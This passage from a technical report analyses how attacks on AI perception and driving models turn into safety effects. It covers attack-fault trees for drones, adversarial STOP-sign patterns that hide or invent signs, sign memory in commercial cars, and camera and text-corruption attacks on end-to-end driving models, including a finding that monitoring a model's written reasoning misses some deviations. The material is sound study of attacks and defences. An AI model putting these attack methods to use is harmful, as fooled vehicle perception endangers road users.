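| Link that is harder to jam | 0.021 | 0.062 |

With these numbers, a drone with the better link is safer than one with the ordinary link, even if the attacker can usually evade the first drone's detector and the second drone's detector works as tested.

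### Generating the trees with SAFT-GT

A tree for real software can have hundreds of events, too many to draw by hand. Pekaric, Groner and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Safety and Security in Complex Systems*, describe SAFT-GT, a toolchain that generates attack-fault trees for a running system. A safety expert still draws the fault tree and marks the events that an attacker could cause. The toolchain then goes through five steps:

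1. It records which software components exchange data.
2. It identifies the software packages that each component uses, starting from an engineer's description of the system.
3. It searches public databases for known vulnerabilities in those packages and builds attack trees from them.
4. It attaches these trees to the marked events, if the affected component and the type of damage match. Ready-made fragments supply the steps in between.
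5. It converts the result into a dynamic fault tree, which can represent the order of events, and a program called Storm calculates the mean time until the top event.

The drone's control software can use the result to decide whether to change its behaviour, for example by flying back to its starting point. Pekaric and colleagues write that a falling mean time indicates a more secure state. This must be a slip, since a shorter time means the accident comes sooner.

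Pekaric and colleagues tried the toolchain on a laboratory quadcopter that received its route over Wi-Fi. One hazard was that the quadcopter might fly into a person, which could happen if an attacker flooded the system with messages and the control messages got lost. The search found 77 relevant vulnerabilities, and the hand-drawn tree for this hazard grew from 33 nodes to 1,845. They acknowledge that their text search may have added false matches and that models of this size are rather unrealistic.

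A full run took about 15 minutes. Finding packages and vulnerabilities took nearly all of that time, and building and analysing the largest tree took about 25 seconds. Pekaric and colleagues say that the toolchain can support real-time applications, but it needs a full run whenever the system's configuration changes, and 15 minutes is a long time for a small drone in flight.

They also presented the toolchain to seven researchers at a workshop. Six rated the overall approach relevant or very relevant, but only one rated it applicable, and the other six were neutral. The participants answered the applicability questions before hearing how the toolchain combines the trees, and none had used it. Neither the workshop nor the laboratory trial tested whether the calculated times were realistic.

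SAFT-GT would probably miss the most important steps in the attack on the surveillance drone. It looks for known flaws in software packages, but false GPS signals exploit the way a receiver selects between signals, and a learned detector can be easy to deceive even if its code has no flaws. The toolchain lets an analyst add such attacks by hand.

### Bayesian networks for shared causes

Trees normally treat their basic events as independent, an assumption that fails when two events have the same cause. Suppose the developer adds a second detector to the drone, trained on the same data as the first. The attacker has a copy of this data in one case out of four and can use it to practise. Each detector misses the false signals with a probability of 0.8 if the attacker has the data and 0.1 otherwise. The overall probability of a miss is then:

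0.25 × 0.8 + 0.75 × 0.1 = 0.275

An analyst who treated the detectors as independent would multiply 0.275 by itself and conclude that both miss with a probability of 0.076. But both become unreliable in the same situation. If their misses are independent once we know whether the attacker has the data, the correct figure is more than twice as high:

0.25 × 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.75 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.168

A Bayesian network can represent this shared cause. It is a diagram in which each event has a table giving its probability for every combination of its direct causes. The data theft would be one event, with an arrow to each detector. The tables can also represent uncertain links, such as a command that the drone obeys nine times out of ten. An analyst can also use the network to work back from an effect to its cause. If the first detector has missed an attack, the probability that the attacker has the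 data rises from 0.25 to 0.73.

Kolb and colleagues describe fault trees and attack trees as special cases of Bayesian networks, in which the tables reproduce the gates. They consider the trees easier to read. The networks also need more numbers, since an event with five yes-or-no causes has a table with 32 rows. Bhosale (2025), in *Automatic Risk Management for Industrial Control Systems*, automated part of this work with Python programs that build networks from structured descriptions of a plant, and demonstrated the method on a modular production system.

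### Can anyone know the probability of an attack?

Engineers can measure how often rotors break, but the past frequency of attacks may be a poor guide to future ones, because attackers choose their targets and change their methods when a defence works. Incident records can supply some figures, but one expert at the SAFT-GT workshop pointed out that many successful attacks go unrecorded, and was therefore sceptical of calculated probabilities.

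SAFT-GT itself shows how fragile such numbers can be. It uses public scores that estimate how likely attackers are to exploit a known vulnerability, and converts each score into a rate:

λ = −ln(1 − score) / 30 days

For a score of 0.1, the average time until an attack is 1/λ, or about 285 days. But Pekaric and colleagues also describe the score as a probability over 12 months, and using that period in the formula would give an average of about nine and a half years. They advise users to ignore the absolute result and watch how it changes, for instance after somebody discovers a new vulnerability. This is sensible, but the comparison can still mislead if attackers change their behaviour in the meantime.

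An alternative is to rank attacks by their cost to the attacker. *Quantitative analysis of attack-fault trees via Markov decision processes* (Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg, 2024) gives accidental failures a probability and attack steps a cost, then finds the attacker's best trade-offs between cost and chance of success. In a small example, losing either of two components shuts a system down. A component is lost only if it has a random fault, with a probability of 0.5, and the attacker spends 10 units attacking it. An attacker who must decide in advance can spend 10 units for a 0.5 chance of success or 20 for a 0.75 chance. An attacker who can see the faults first gets the 0.75 chance for at most 10 units, and for 7.5 on average, because they need to attack only one faulty component, and can spend nothing if neither has a fault.

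The same applies to the drone, where an attacker who waits for the link to fail by accident saves the cost of jamming it. With costs in the tree, an analyst can also ask whether any attack is possible below a certain budget, a type of question that *Querying Attack-Fault-Defense Trees* (2025) discusses. Costs are also estimates, and they fall when better tools appear, but the price of a radio transmitter is easier to find out than an attacker's intentions.

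Analysts can also use ranges for probabilities they don't know exactly. If the detector's miss rate is anywhere from 0.1 to 0.8, the probability of the top event is between 0.088 and 0.261 with the ordinary link, and between 0.021 and 0.062 with the better one. These ranges do not overlap, so the better link is safer for any miss rate from 0.1 to 0.8. If they had overlapped, the developer would have needed to test the detector more before choosing a link.

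Some questions need no probabilities at all. A minimal cut set is a smallest set of basic events that is enough to cause the top event. The drone's tree has five:

- the navigation hardware fails;
- the attacker jams the link, the receiver accepts the false signals, and the detector misses them;
- the attacker jams the link, the receiver accepts the false signals, and the planner fails;
- the link fails by accident, the receiver accepts the false signals, and the detector misses them;
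- the link fails by accident, the receiver accepts the false signals, and the planner fails.

The receiver accepts the false signals in all four sets that involve an attack. A receiver that reliably rejected them, perhaps by comparing GPS with the drone's motion sensors, would block all four. A link that nobody could jam would block only two, because the link could still fail by accident. However, the list is the same whether the detector misses one attack in ten or eight in ten, so the developer cannot use it to judge how much the detector helps.

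## STOP signs: does fooling the detector make the car run the sign?

A STOP sign is a convenient test of the link between an attack and its safety effect because it is easy to see whether the car stops before the line or drives over it. Since 2017, researchers have designed printed patterns that make object detectors miss these signs. Most of them measured component-level success, defined here as the share of camera frames in which the detector misses the sign. System-level success means that the car does something unsafe, such as crossing the stop line. Measuring it requires a closed-loop test, in which the car's movement changes what its camera records next.

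### Few researchers had tested the whole car

*SoK* (Shen, Wang and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 53 papers on the security of AI in autonomous driving and found that 25.4% of the works included some system-level test, while the rest tested only the AI component. Among works on camera-based object detectors, the most studied component, only 7.4% included a system-level test. An earlier review of drone security had found system-level tests in every attack paper.

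There were already reasons to doubt that fooling the detector makes the car dangerous. In *Evaluating Adversarial Attacks on Driving Safety in Vision-Based Autonomous Vehicles*, Zhang, Lou and colleagues (2021) found that an attack could badly reduce a detector's precision but hardly affect safety. Many of the false objects the detector reported were at the roadside, out of the car's way. Shen and colleagues also ran three STOP-sign attacks in a simulator, under 45 combinations of speed, weather and lighting. All three were very effective against the detector, but two never made the car cross the stop line, and the third did so only at 10 mph.

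### Zero violations in 2023

Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023), in *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?*, added measurements from a real road. They printed full-size STOP signs with the patterns from three published attacks (RP2, SIB and FTE) and filmed the signs from 45 metres down to 4 metres. They then ran four detectors on the videos and measured the detection rate in each of nine distance ranges.

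They then fed these rates into a driving simulator. If a detector had missed the sign in 60% of frames at some distance, the simulator randomly deleted 60% of the detections at that distance. The simulated car also had a tracker, a route planner and controls for steering and braking. It approached the sign at 25, 30 and 35 mph, with ten runs per setting.

| Detector | Attack | Frames missed, attacked sign | Frames missed, clean sign | Stop-line violations |
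|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLO v2 | RP2 | 71.2% | 66.4% | 0% |
| YOLO v3 | SIB | 53.1% | 44.5% | 0% |
| YOLO v3 | FTE | 53.3% | 44.5% | 0% |
| YOLO v5 | FTE | 41.0% | 26.0% | 0% |
| Faster R-CNN | SIB | 5.2% | 0% | 0% |

Component-level attack success reached 71.2%, yet the car never crossed the line. The contrast is smaller than it looks because Wang, Luo and colleagues averaged the misses over the whole approach, and the older detectors cannot find even a clean sign at the far end. The column for clean signs is calculated from their detection rates in the same way. On this measure, YOLO v2 missed a clean sign in 66.4% of frames, so the attack added less than five percentage points. Between 10 and 15 metres, YOLO v2 detected the attacked sign slightly more often than the clean one.

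The zeros for YOLO v2 are also less certain than the others. At 35 mph the car needs about 20 metres to stop, and YOLO v2 never detected a clean sign from farther away than that. In the published results, the car stopped for every clean sign. But a later comparison in the same paper omits YOLO v2 at 30 and 35 mph because it excludes settings in which the car sometimes failed to stop without an attack.

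### Why the car still stopped

A tracker links detections from one frame to the next and keeps a record, called a track, of each object. With settings from Baidu's Apollo driving software, for example, the tracker starts a track after four consecutive detections and deletes it after six consecutive misses. While the track exists, the planner treats the sign as present, even in frames where the detector misses it.

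To make the car run the sign, an attacker must therefore prevent or destroy the track before the car reaches its braking distance, which is about 15 metres at 30 mph. Between 20 and 15 metres, YOLO v3 still detected the sign with the SIB pattern in 90.4% of frames. If misses are independent, the probability of six misses in a row is 0.096⁶, or less than one in a million.

The simulator deleted detections at random, so its misses were independent. On a road, a pattern that fools the detector in one frame will often fool it in the next, because the distance and angle have hardly changed. Long runs of misses are then more likely than calculated, and the real car may be less safe than the simulated one.

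The result also depends on how hard the car brakes. A car with speed v and deceleration a needs a distance of v²/(2a) to stop. At 35 mph, or 15.6 metres per second, this gives:

- 20 metres with hard braking at 6 m/s²;
- 36 metres with gentle braking at 3.4 m/s².

A car that brakes gently has to recognise the sign from farther away, where the patterns work better. The FTE pattern hid the sign from YOLO v5 in 11.8% of frames at 20 to 25 metres, but in all frames at 35 to 40 metres. When Wang, Luo and colleagues simulated this attack with gentle braking, violations occurred in 20% of runs with Apollo's tracker settings and 50% with those of Autoware, another driving system. With hard braking, there were none. The researchers give no violation rate for a clean sign in this test. YOLO v5 found a clean sign in only a quarter of frames at 35 to 40 metres, so the attack may not account for all of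 these violations.

### An attack designed around the whole car

Wang, Luo and colleagues then found two reasons why the patterns were weak at the distances that mattered. The designers had prepared their patterns equally for signs of every apparent size, although a car at constant speed records far more frames in which the sign is small and distant. They had also included distances shorter than the car's braking distance, where the attack makes no difference because the car can't stop in time whether or not it detects the sign.

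The redesigned attack, SysAdv, targets the stretch of road between the braking distance and the farthest point at which the detector normally finds a sign. It raised the average violation rate from zero to about 70%.

| Detector | 25 mph | 30 mph | 35 mph |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLO v2 | 100% | Not included | Not included |
| YOLO v3 | 40% | 100% | Not included |
| YOLO v5 | 10% | 80% | 100% |

The table shows violations under SysAdv, again with ten runs per setting. The attack was least effective at 25 mph, because a slower car can start braking as late as about 10 metres from the sign, and the patterns for YOLO v3 and v5 often failed at close range. The 10% for YOLO v5 required a further change to the pattern.

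Ranking these attacks by their average success against the detector would put them in the wrong order. SysAdv hid the sign from YOLO v5 in 62.3% of frames and caused a violation in every run at 35 mph. The original RP2 attack on YOLO v2 had a higher average success rate, 71.2%, but caused no violations. The outcomes differed because of where the detectors missed the sign. Between 20 and 25 metres, SysAdv raised YOLO v5's miss rate from 11.8% to 93.4%.

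A low speed can also help the attacker. In the simulation by Shen and colleagues, the only successful attack worked at 10 mph because the slow car recorded so many frames near the sign that the tracker eventually deleted the sign. An analyst who tests a single speed could miss attacks that work only at higher or lower speeds.

The results for STOP signs also do not apply to other objects. Wang, Luo and colleagues tested a printed T-shirt that hides a pedestrian from the detector. Even the original version, designed without considering the rest of the car, led to collisions in about 47% of simulated runs. The SysAdv version raised this to about 82%.

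### Later tests with a defence

In *AdROD*, Wu, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested a SysAdv pattern in a closed loop, using a different simulator. Their car started to brake once it had detected the sign in at least three frames within a short period, two of them consecutive. It always stopped in time for a clean sign at speeds from 20 to 40 km/h. With the pattern on the sign, the undefended car missed more stops as its speed rose. At 40 km/h it missed more than half its stops in one version of the test, and more than 10% even when the pattern's brightness fully matched its surroundings.

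Their defence generates several slightly different detectors as the car drives and combines their results, so an attacker cannot know in advance which detectors the pattern has to deceive. One version runs all the time and missed no stops. The other saves computing power by starting only when a tracked sign suddenly disappears, which makes deliberate use of the tracker that had protected the car incidentally in 2023. This version rarely missed a stop, and only at 40 km/h, when the car had few frames in which to establish a track.

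Wu and colleagues also tested attack patterns tailored to the defence. These raised the share of images in which the attack succeeded from 19.5% to at most 25.7%. This component-level test did not measure how often a tailored pattern would make the defended car miss a stop.

Their outdoor test gives reason for caution about the simulated violations. They fixed a printed pattern to a real STOP sign and drove a camera towards it. The pattern had no effect between 20 and 12 metres, then hid the sign in 78% of frames between 12 and 8 metres and in all frames between 8 and 4 metres. A car at 40 km/h that brakes at 6 m/s² needs only about 10 metres to stop, so it would probably have detected this sign in time.

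*RACF* (2026), a study of a defence that corrects a car's distance estimates, found in closed-loop trials that an attack's success depended mainly on how much of the sign the pattern covered. The strong attacks covered 90% to 100% of it. An attacker with no knowledge of AI could have a similar effect by nailing a board over the sign.

### Four commercial cars

The cars in these experiments used detectors that researchers could inspect. Manufacturers keep theirs secret, so an attacker would have to develop a pattern on a public detector and hope that it also works on the car. Wang, Xie and colleagues tried this approach on four recent car models from leading brands in the US in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (2024), which they presented at the NDSS security conference in 2025. The study has the same first author as the 2023 experiment.

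They used RP2, SIB and FTE again, each in two versions developed on different public detectors. One car recognised both STOP signs and speed limits, and the other three recognised only one of the two, which made five pairings of car and sign. With six patterns, that gave 30 combinations, and they tested each three times.

Twenty-eight combinations had no effect. The other two worked every time, and both hid a STOP sign from the same car, one with RP2 and one with SIB. The overall success rate was 6.67%, compared with an average of 51.6% that the original papers reported for patterns transferred to unfamiliar detectors. The reported transfer rates were only 18.9% for RP2 and 46.1% for SIB. FTE, which had a reported transfer rate of 89.8%, failed on all four cars.

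An attack that succeeds 60% of the time would still fail three times in a row in about 6% of cases, so three failures do not show that an attack never works. The 28 failed combinations together are much better evidence that these patterns rarely transfer to these cars. Wang, Xie and colleagues estimate that their results apply to at least a third of the sign-recognition systems sold in the US in 2023. They counted all the sales of five brands, but tested only one model from each of four of those brands.

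The team also didn't test whether the car would brake. They counted an attack as successful if the sign failed to appear on the dashboard. They drove at 5 mph, the speed limit in the rooftop car park they used. At that speed, a car has several times as long to detect a sign as it would on a street, which probably makes the sign harder to hide.

### How sign memory changes the odds

While looking for an explanation, Wang, Xie and colleagues found that three of the four cars still treated a sign as present after it was removed. They showed a sign to a stationary car for one to three seconds, removed it, waited up to a minute and then drove past the empty spot. A tracker typically keeps an object for less than three seconds after the last detection, but these cars kept the sign in memory until they had passed its location.

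Suppose that a car has n chances to detect and store a sign on its approach, and that an attack succeeds at each chance with probability p, independently of the others. To hide a real sign, the attack has to succeed every time, since a single detection is enough for the car to store the sign. This works like an AND gate in the drone's tree:

P(hide) = p × p × … × p = pⁿ

To invent a sign that does not exist, the attack needs to succeed only once, as at an OR gate, so it fails only if every attempt fails:

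P(invent) = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With five chances, the same component-level success leads to very different results:

| Success at each chance | Hiding a sign | Inventing a sign |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.0003 | 0.672 |
| 0.5 | 0.031 | 0.969 |
| 0.8 | 0.328 | 0.9997 |
| 0.9 | 0.590 | 0.99999 |

If an attack works half the time at each of five independent chances, it hides a sign on about 3% of approaches and makes the detector report a nonexistent one on about 97%. If glare or the angle of the sign decides the outcome for the whole approach, all five chances have the same result and both probabilities are p, here 50%. Real attacks probably lie between these cases.

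Success also varies with distance. Wang, Xie and colleagues therefore divide the approach into k equal ranges and measure the success rates f₁ to fₖ. If the detector normally finds the sign from a distance d, the car travels at speed v, and storing a sign takes a time t, the number of chances is n = d/(v × t). Their measures for hiding attacks (SysHA) and appearing attacks (SysAA) are:

SysHA = (f₁ × f₂ × … × fₖ)^(n/k)

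SysAA = 1 − [(1 − f₁) × (1 − f₂) × … × (1 − fₖ)]^(n/k)

If all the rates equal p, these become the simple formulas above. SysHA is zero if the rate at any single range is zero, however well the attack works at other ranges, and SysAA is one if the rate at any single range is one.

SysHA can be much lower than an attack's published success rate. In six ranges from 0 to 30 metres, the RP2 attack on YOLO v2 hid the sign in 41.8%, 10.0%, 23.8%, 65.4%, 99.9% and 100% of frames, an average of 56.8%. At 35 mph, a car that takes one second to store a sign has n = 30/(15.6 × 1) = 1.92 chances to do so. The exponent is then 1.92/6 = 0.32, and SysHA is 20%. If storing takes a quarter of a second, the exponent is 1.28 and SysHA is 0.2%.

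The time t therefore matters a great deal, but the tests on the cars showed only that it is one second or less. Wang, Xie and colleagues averaged over values of t from 0.05 to 1 second and over three speeds and got 6.6% for this attack, a figure that is more reliable as an order of magnitude than as an exact value.

Memory can also reverse which of two attacks succeeds more often. When SIB's designers could inspect the target detector, its hiding pattern had about three times the per-frame success rate of its appearing pattern. With memory included, the hiding pattern succeeds on 45.1% of approaches and the appearing pattern on 87.6%.

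Memory does not fully explain why the commercial cars resisted the attacks. The one car without memory resisted every pattern, while the car deceived by two patterns had memory. The secret detectors may differ too much from the public ones for the attacks to work, or the manufacturers may have set them to favour certain signs.

### Invented signs must appear early enough

Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025) provide evidence in *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving* that invented signs are a practical problem. Their attack, DiffSign, uses an image generator to make pictures that look like logos or street art to people but like traffic signs to a detector. The displays of two commercial cars showed a false 5 km/h speed limit or a false children-crossing sign in 97% of passes. This fits the prediction that inventing a sign is easier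 than hiding one, although DiffSign is also newer and stronger than the attacks in the earlier study.

A sign that appears on the car's display does not necessarily change how the car drives. Ma and colleagues tested this in a simulator, with ten runs per attack. DiffSign made the car stop needlessly every time, while three earlier patterns never did. The car recognised the earlier patterns only at short range, too late for them to affect its decision. In outdoor measurements, one of the earlier patterns worked from about 15 metres and DiffSign from 30 metres.

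A single success is therefore enough only if it comes early and the software acts on it. For some systems, including those without a separate tracker or planner, the false sign must also stay in view. *Dynamic Deception* (Jamshidiyan Tehrani, Gabriel and colleagues, 2026) tested one such system in simulation. A false STOP sign on one pedestrian's clothing never stopped the car in ten runs, but two pedestrians who walked along with the car stopped it in up to half of the runs.

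### A feature that blocks one attack and helps another

Manufacturers presumably added sign memory to cars for the driver's convenience, so that a STOP sign or speed limit stays on the display when a lorry blocks the view. In the chain, this memory is an unplanned countermeasure against attacks that hide signs, but also a vulnerability that attackers can exploit by making the car detect signs that aren't there. The two attacks need separate rows because a single row for "attack on sign recognition" cannot record both roles, and because their safety effects differ.

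| Link | Hiding a STOP sign | Inventing a STOP sign |
|---|---|---|
| Attack | A pattern on the real sign | A picture on a billboard, a vehicle or clothing |
| Security effect | The detector misses a real sign | The detector reports a false sign |
| Safety effect | The car enters a junction without stopping | The car stops where drivers behind do not expect it |
| Role of sign memory | Protects, because one detection is enough to store the sign | Harms, because one false detection may be enough |

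A manufacturer cannot remove this conflict just by making the memory stricter. Suppose the car stores a sign only after detecting it twice in five chances, instead of once. An attack that invents a sign with probability 0.2 at each chance now succeeds on 26% of approaches instead of 67%. But an attack that hides a sign with probability 0.8 at each chance succeeds on 74% instead of 33%, because it now works even if the car detects the sign once. The safer setting depends on the road, because a missed STOP sign is most dangerous at a junction with fast cross traffic, and a needless stop on a fast road with traffic close behind.

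A map of known signs could help against both attacks, since the car could use it to find signs the detector missed and to flag detected signs that are not on the map. The map would have to be current, and the car would still need a rule for temporary signs at roadworks.

Defences inside the detector can create the same conflict. Ma and colleagues tested one called NutNet, which looks for suspicious regions in the image. It reduced DiffSign's success rate to 44%, but the detector then found only 4% of genuine signs. A car with this defence would resist some fake signs but miss nearly all the real ones, even if no attacker had tried to hide them.

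Sign memory was probably not designed for security, so engineers may not think to protect it. A software update that shortened it, perhaps to clear old speed limits from the display sooner, could make hiding attacks easier. Tests of the detector alone would miss this because the detector would not have changed. If the analyst lists the memory as a countermeasure, along with the closed-loop tests that support it, engineers who change the memory will know which tests to repeat.

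## Driving systems trained end to end: attacks measured in simulated and small real vehicles

In the 2023 STOP-sign simulations, no published attack made the car cross the line. Researchers could trace this to a separate tracker, which kept the sign in memory while the detector missed it. An end-to-end driving system has no separate tracker to inspect. Developers train it as a whole to turn sensor data into driving commands or a trajectory, which is the path the car should follow over the next few seconds.

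### What an analyst can no longer watch

Attacks are hard to trace through a driving system trained end to end, such as Transfuser, a research system from 2021. Transfuser condenses camera images and laser measurements into a list of 512 numbers. Another network uses these numbers to predict points that the car should drive through, and a controller converts the points into steering, throttle and brake. An analyst can look at the images and the predicted points, but none of the 512 numbers simply means "STOP sign ahead". If an altered image leaves the predicted points unchanged, nobody can tell which part of the system absorbed the fault or whether it would do so again at another speed. *Cybersecurity Testing and Attack Propagation Analysis of Autonomous Driving Software* (Roberts, 2025) covers software built from separate modules, where analysts can follow an attack from the sensor to the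 controls.

The loss is only partial in many newer systems. In *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, Guan, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out that most now keep some internal structure, such as a map of occupied space, and count as end to end because developers train that structure to serve the final plan. The research system Interfuser also predicts where nearby objects are and which traffic rules apply, and a safety controller uses these predictions to restrict the car's commands. Guan and colleagues still warn that failures can be harder to debug than in modular software. Analysts therefore rely mostly on altering the input and measuring what the car does.

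### Three camera attacks on a 1,130-metre route

Sahu, Hazra and colleagues (2026), in *AD²*, did this with Transfuser and Interfuser in CARLA, a driving simulator. Both cars drove the same 1,130-metre town route in dense traffic. The attacker could neither inspect nor query the driving system, and the attacks affected only the cameras:

- Blur imitated the effect of sound waves on a camera's image stabiliser.
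- Ghost objects were small digital changes that make object detectors report things that aren't there.
- Interference imitated electromagnetic signals that leave coloured strips across the picture.

The cameras delivered 20 frames a second. Sahu and colleagues attacked every frame, every fourth frame or every eleventh frame (about twice a second).

They measured the result with CARLA's driving score:

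DS = R × P

R is the percentage of the route that the car completes. P starts at 1, and each infraction multiplies it by a penalty factor:

- 0.5 for hitting a pedestrian;
- 0.6 for hitting a vehicle;
- 0.65 for hitting a fixed object;
- 0.7 for running a red light;
- 0.8 for running a STOP sign.

With blur on every fourth frame, Interfuser completed 74.66% of the route, had one collision and ran one red light. Its reported P was 0.35, which is 0.5 × 0.7, so the car must have hit a pedestrian. The driving score was 74.66 × 0.35 = 26.13.

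Without an attack, Transfuser scored 100 and Interfuser 74.2. The table gives their scores under attack.

| Attack | Transfuser: every frame | Every 4th | Every 11th | Interfuser: every frame | Every 4th | Every 11th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blur | 0.1 | 18.0 | 36.0 | 1.5 | 26.1 | 70.0 |
| Ghost objects, weaker | 23.4 | 1.1 | 60.0 | 70.0 | 70.0 | 42.0 |
| Ghost objects, stronger | 5.4 | 21.6 | 60.0 | 50.0 | 35.0 | 42.0 |
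| Interference, low | 13.0 | 13.0 | 60.0 | 70.0 | 100 | 60.0 |
| Interference, medium | 69.9 | 100 | 21.6 | 100 | 42.0 | 70.0 |
| Interference, high | 0.3 | 100 | 21.6 | 60.0 | 12.6 | 100 |

Sahu and colleagues report a worst drop of 99%, when continuous blur cut Transfuser's score from 100 to 0.1. The car had 11 collisions and ran three red lights before it got stuck about two thirds of the way along the route.

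Continuous strong interference gave Transfuser almost the same score, 0.3, but this time the car got stuck after about three metres and committed no infractions. Judged by score alone, the two attacks look equally severe, although one car kept hitting things and the other blocked the road. *Adversarial Flow Matching for Imperceptible Attacks on End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) proposes a better way to record such tests, counting cars that stall separately from cars that leave the road or the route. The penalty factors don't work as severity ratings either, because running two red lights multiplies the score by 0.49, a slightly larger penalty than for hitting a pedestrian.

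### How much one route can support

Three of the interference attacks raised Interfuser's score from 74.2 to 100. Without an attack, the car drove so cautiously, with needless stops, that it ran out of time. Under attack, it finished the route in 16 of 18 settings. The unattacked run is therefore a poor baseline, and the higher scores are not evidence that interference improves driving.

The reported penalties are exact products of the factors, which suggests a single run per setting. With only one run, chance matters a great deal. Sahu and colleagues note that a slight change in one command can alter how the surrounding traffic behaves, and that the simulator has some randomness. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) reports that the same system's score varies by about 5 points between runs on a newer CARLA benchmark with 220 routes. On a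 single route, one chance collision with a vehicle can lower the score by up to 40 points. The continuous blur result is still convincing, because both cars did very badly and scores rose steadily as the attacks became less frequent. The interference results show no such pattern, and repeated runs might well change their order.

Interfuser's performance fell less than Transfuser's under most attacks, which Sahu and colleagues attribute to Interfuser's safety controller. That is plausible, but the two systems differ in many other ways. Running Interfuser with and without the controller would test the explanation directly.

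Both systems are also old for this field. In *Off the Rails* (2026), an attack succeeded against all four planners tested, including DiffusionDrive from 2025, and led to collision rates of 25.8% to 50.7%. Newer systems are therefore vulnerable too, but this evidence comes from checking short planned trajectories against recorded traffic, so it does not show how a car's errors would affect its later driving.

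### An attack detector without a response

Sahu and colleagues also built a countermeasure, a small neural network that compares the views from three overlapping cameras and two successive moments. An attack often makes these views inconsistent. The network correctly classified all 4,450 test samples as clean or as one of the three attacks, taking 0.16 milliseconds per sample.

Sahu and colleagues measured only detection. They did not repeat the attacks with the detector connected to the car, so there is no driving score with the countermeasure in place. They suggest that an alarm could switch the car to a backup controller that parks it safely, but leave this to future work.

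The test produced no false alarms on 1,780 clean samples, but false alarms could still be frequent on the road. Even if the samples were independent, the result would be compatible with a true rate of one false alarm in 600 frames, or two a minute at 20 frames a second. A car that parked itself each time would be useless and sometimes dangerous. When only one frame in 11 is bad, the car might do better to discard that frame and continue with the others. Closed-loop runs could compare these responses by counting collisions and needless stops.

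The detector was also trained on the same three attacks used in the test. Sahu and colleagues argue that an attacker would need very precise sound or electromagnetic patterns to evade it. This argument does not apply to the ghost objects, which are digital.

### Systems that write out their reasoning

Some recent driving models seem to restore an intermediate output that an analyst can inspect. NVIDIA's Alpamayo models receive camera images and a short text, then produce a trajectory and a sentence of reasoning, for example that the car should slow down for the vehicle ahead. If the trajectory followed from the reasoning, an analyst could read the text to find where a fault entered.

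Teymoorianfard, Petit and colleagues tested two of these models in May 2026 (*ReasonBreak*). They left the images unchanged and corrupted the text with odd capitals, scrambled words and wrong characters, similar to the errors a poor speech-recognition system makes. The corruption affected the models more than the text's meaning did, since cleanly written malicious instructions had little effect.

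In the open-loop test, the model responded to 195 recorded situations, and its responses did not affect later inputs. The attacker could try up to 100 corrupted texts per situation and needed only one to work. In the closed-loop test, the model drove through 50 simulated scenes with one random corruption at each step.

| Share of successful attacks | Alpamayo 1 | Alpamayo 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning, open loop | 76.5–88.9% | 42.2–62.6% |
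| Reasoning, closed loop | 48–62% | 40–44% |
| Trajectory, open loop | 33.6% | 11.5% |
| Trajectory, closed loop | 72% | 48% |

The highest figure, 89%, comes from the open-loop test, which allowed many attempts. In the closed loop, the reasoning was harder to change but the trajectory was easier to change, probably because small errors accumulate as the car moves. The criteria also differed. The open-loop test required an extra error of one metre, while half a metre over at least four steps was enough in the closed loop. With a one-metre threshold, the closed-loop trajectory rates fall to 58% and 34%, still far above the open-loop ones.

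Changes in a model's written reasoning were only weakly correlated with changes in its trajectory. The trajectory could change even when the text stayed much the same, so monitoring only the text would miss some of the dangerous deviations.

A 72% success rate means that Alpamayo 1 went off course in 36 of 50 scenes, but successful attacks added only about three or four collisions. Alpamayo 1.5 often left the road without any attack, and did so less often under some attacks. Teymoorianfard and colleagues do not treat this as an improvement, since a car that is already failing may just fail in another way. They conclude that the safety impact depends on the model and the type of incident. Where they could compare timing, cars left the road or entered the wrong lane about 0.4 to 1.3 seconds earlier under attack.

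Their countermeasure cleans up the text with fixed rules before the model receives it. It cut the success rate of attacks on Alpamayo 1's overall reasoning from 83.6% to 42.8%. As with the camera detector, they did not report whether it reduced collisions.

### When open-loop scores mislead

Open-loop tests are easy to run and repeat, but they never expose a system to the results of its own actions. *Comfortably Stuck* (2026), a study of driving benchmarks, calls closed-loop testing the more faithful measure for this reason.

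Seyam, Wiederer and colleagues (2026), in *Model-Aware Generation of Safety-Critical Scenes for Robust End-to-End Driving*, found in October 2026 how far the two can diverge. They retrained two planners on different sets of dangerous scenes and tested each version both ways. The danger came from another vehicle, for instance one that cut in, and not from a cyberattack. The problem with the scores would be the same in an attack test. These are the collision rates for DiffusionDrive:

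| Extra training scenes | Open loop | Closed loop |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.67% | 37.5% |
| Dangerous scenes not aimed at any planner | 0.63% | 38.8% |
| Dangerous scenes aimed at DiffusionDrive's own weaknesses | 1.02% | 19.2% |

A developer who chose the version with the best open-loop result would get one that crashed twice as often in the closed loop as the version trained on its own weaknesses.

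DiffusionDrive had detected the other vehicle in 95.9% of the episodes in which it crashed. Detection usually worked but driving failed, the reverse of the STOP-sign result. Testing detection alone can therefore either underestimate or overestimate an attack's effect on driving.

Some open-loop scores match closed-loop results better than others. Wang, Jiang and colleagues compared published results using a rank correlation, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship. How closely a system matched a recorded human path had no significant relationship with its closed-loop driving score. A score based instead on collisions, staying on the road, progress and similar criteria had a correlation of 0.90, though across only eight systems. One very cautious system still ranked third on that score but fifth in the closed-loop test, because the closed-loop test penalised slow driving.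 None of these systems was under attack, and an attack could change the relationship.

Closed-loop simulators also differ in what they include. In some of the tests in *Lao Siji* (2026), the simulator reconstructs real scenes, but the other road users repeat their recorded movements. A simulated driver will not brake when the car ahead stops needlessly, so estimates of the danger from such a stop can be inaccurate.

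### Five kinds of attack on a small vehicle

The CARLA runs also didn't capture the effect of delays. The simulator paused until the driving system responded, so a slow response did no harm, whereas a real vehicle would keep moving in the meantime.

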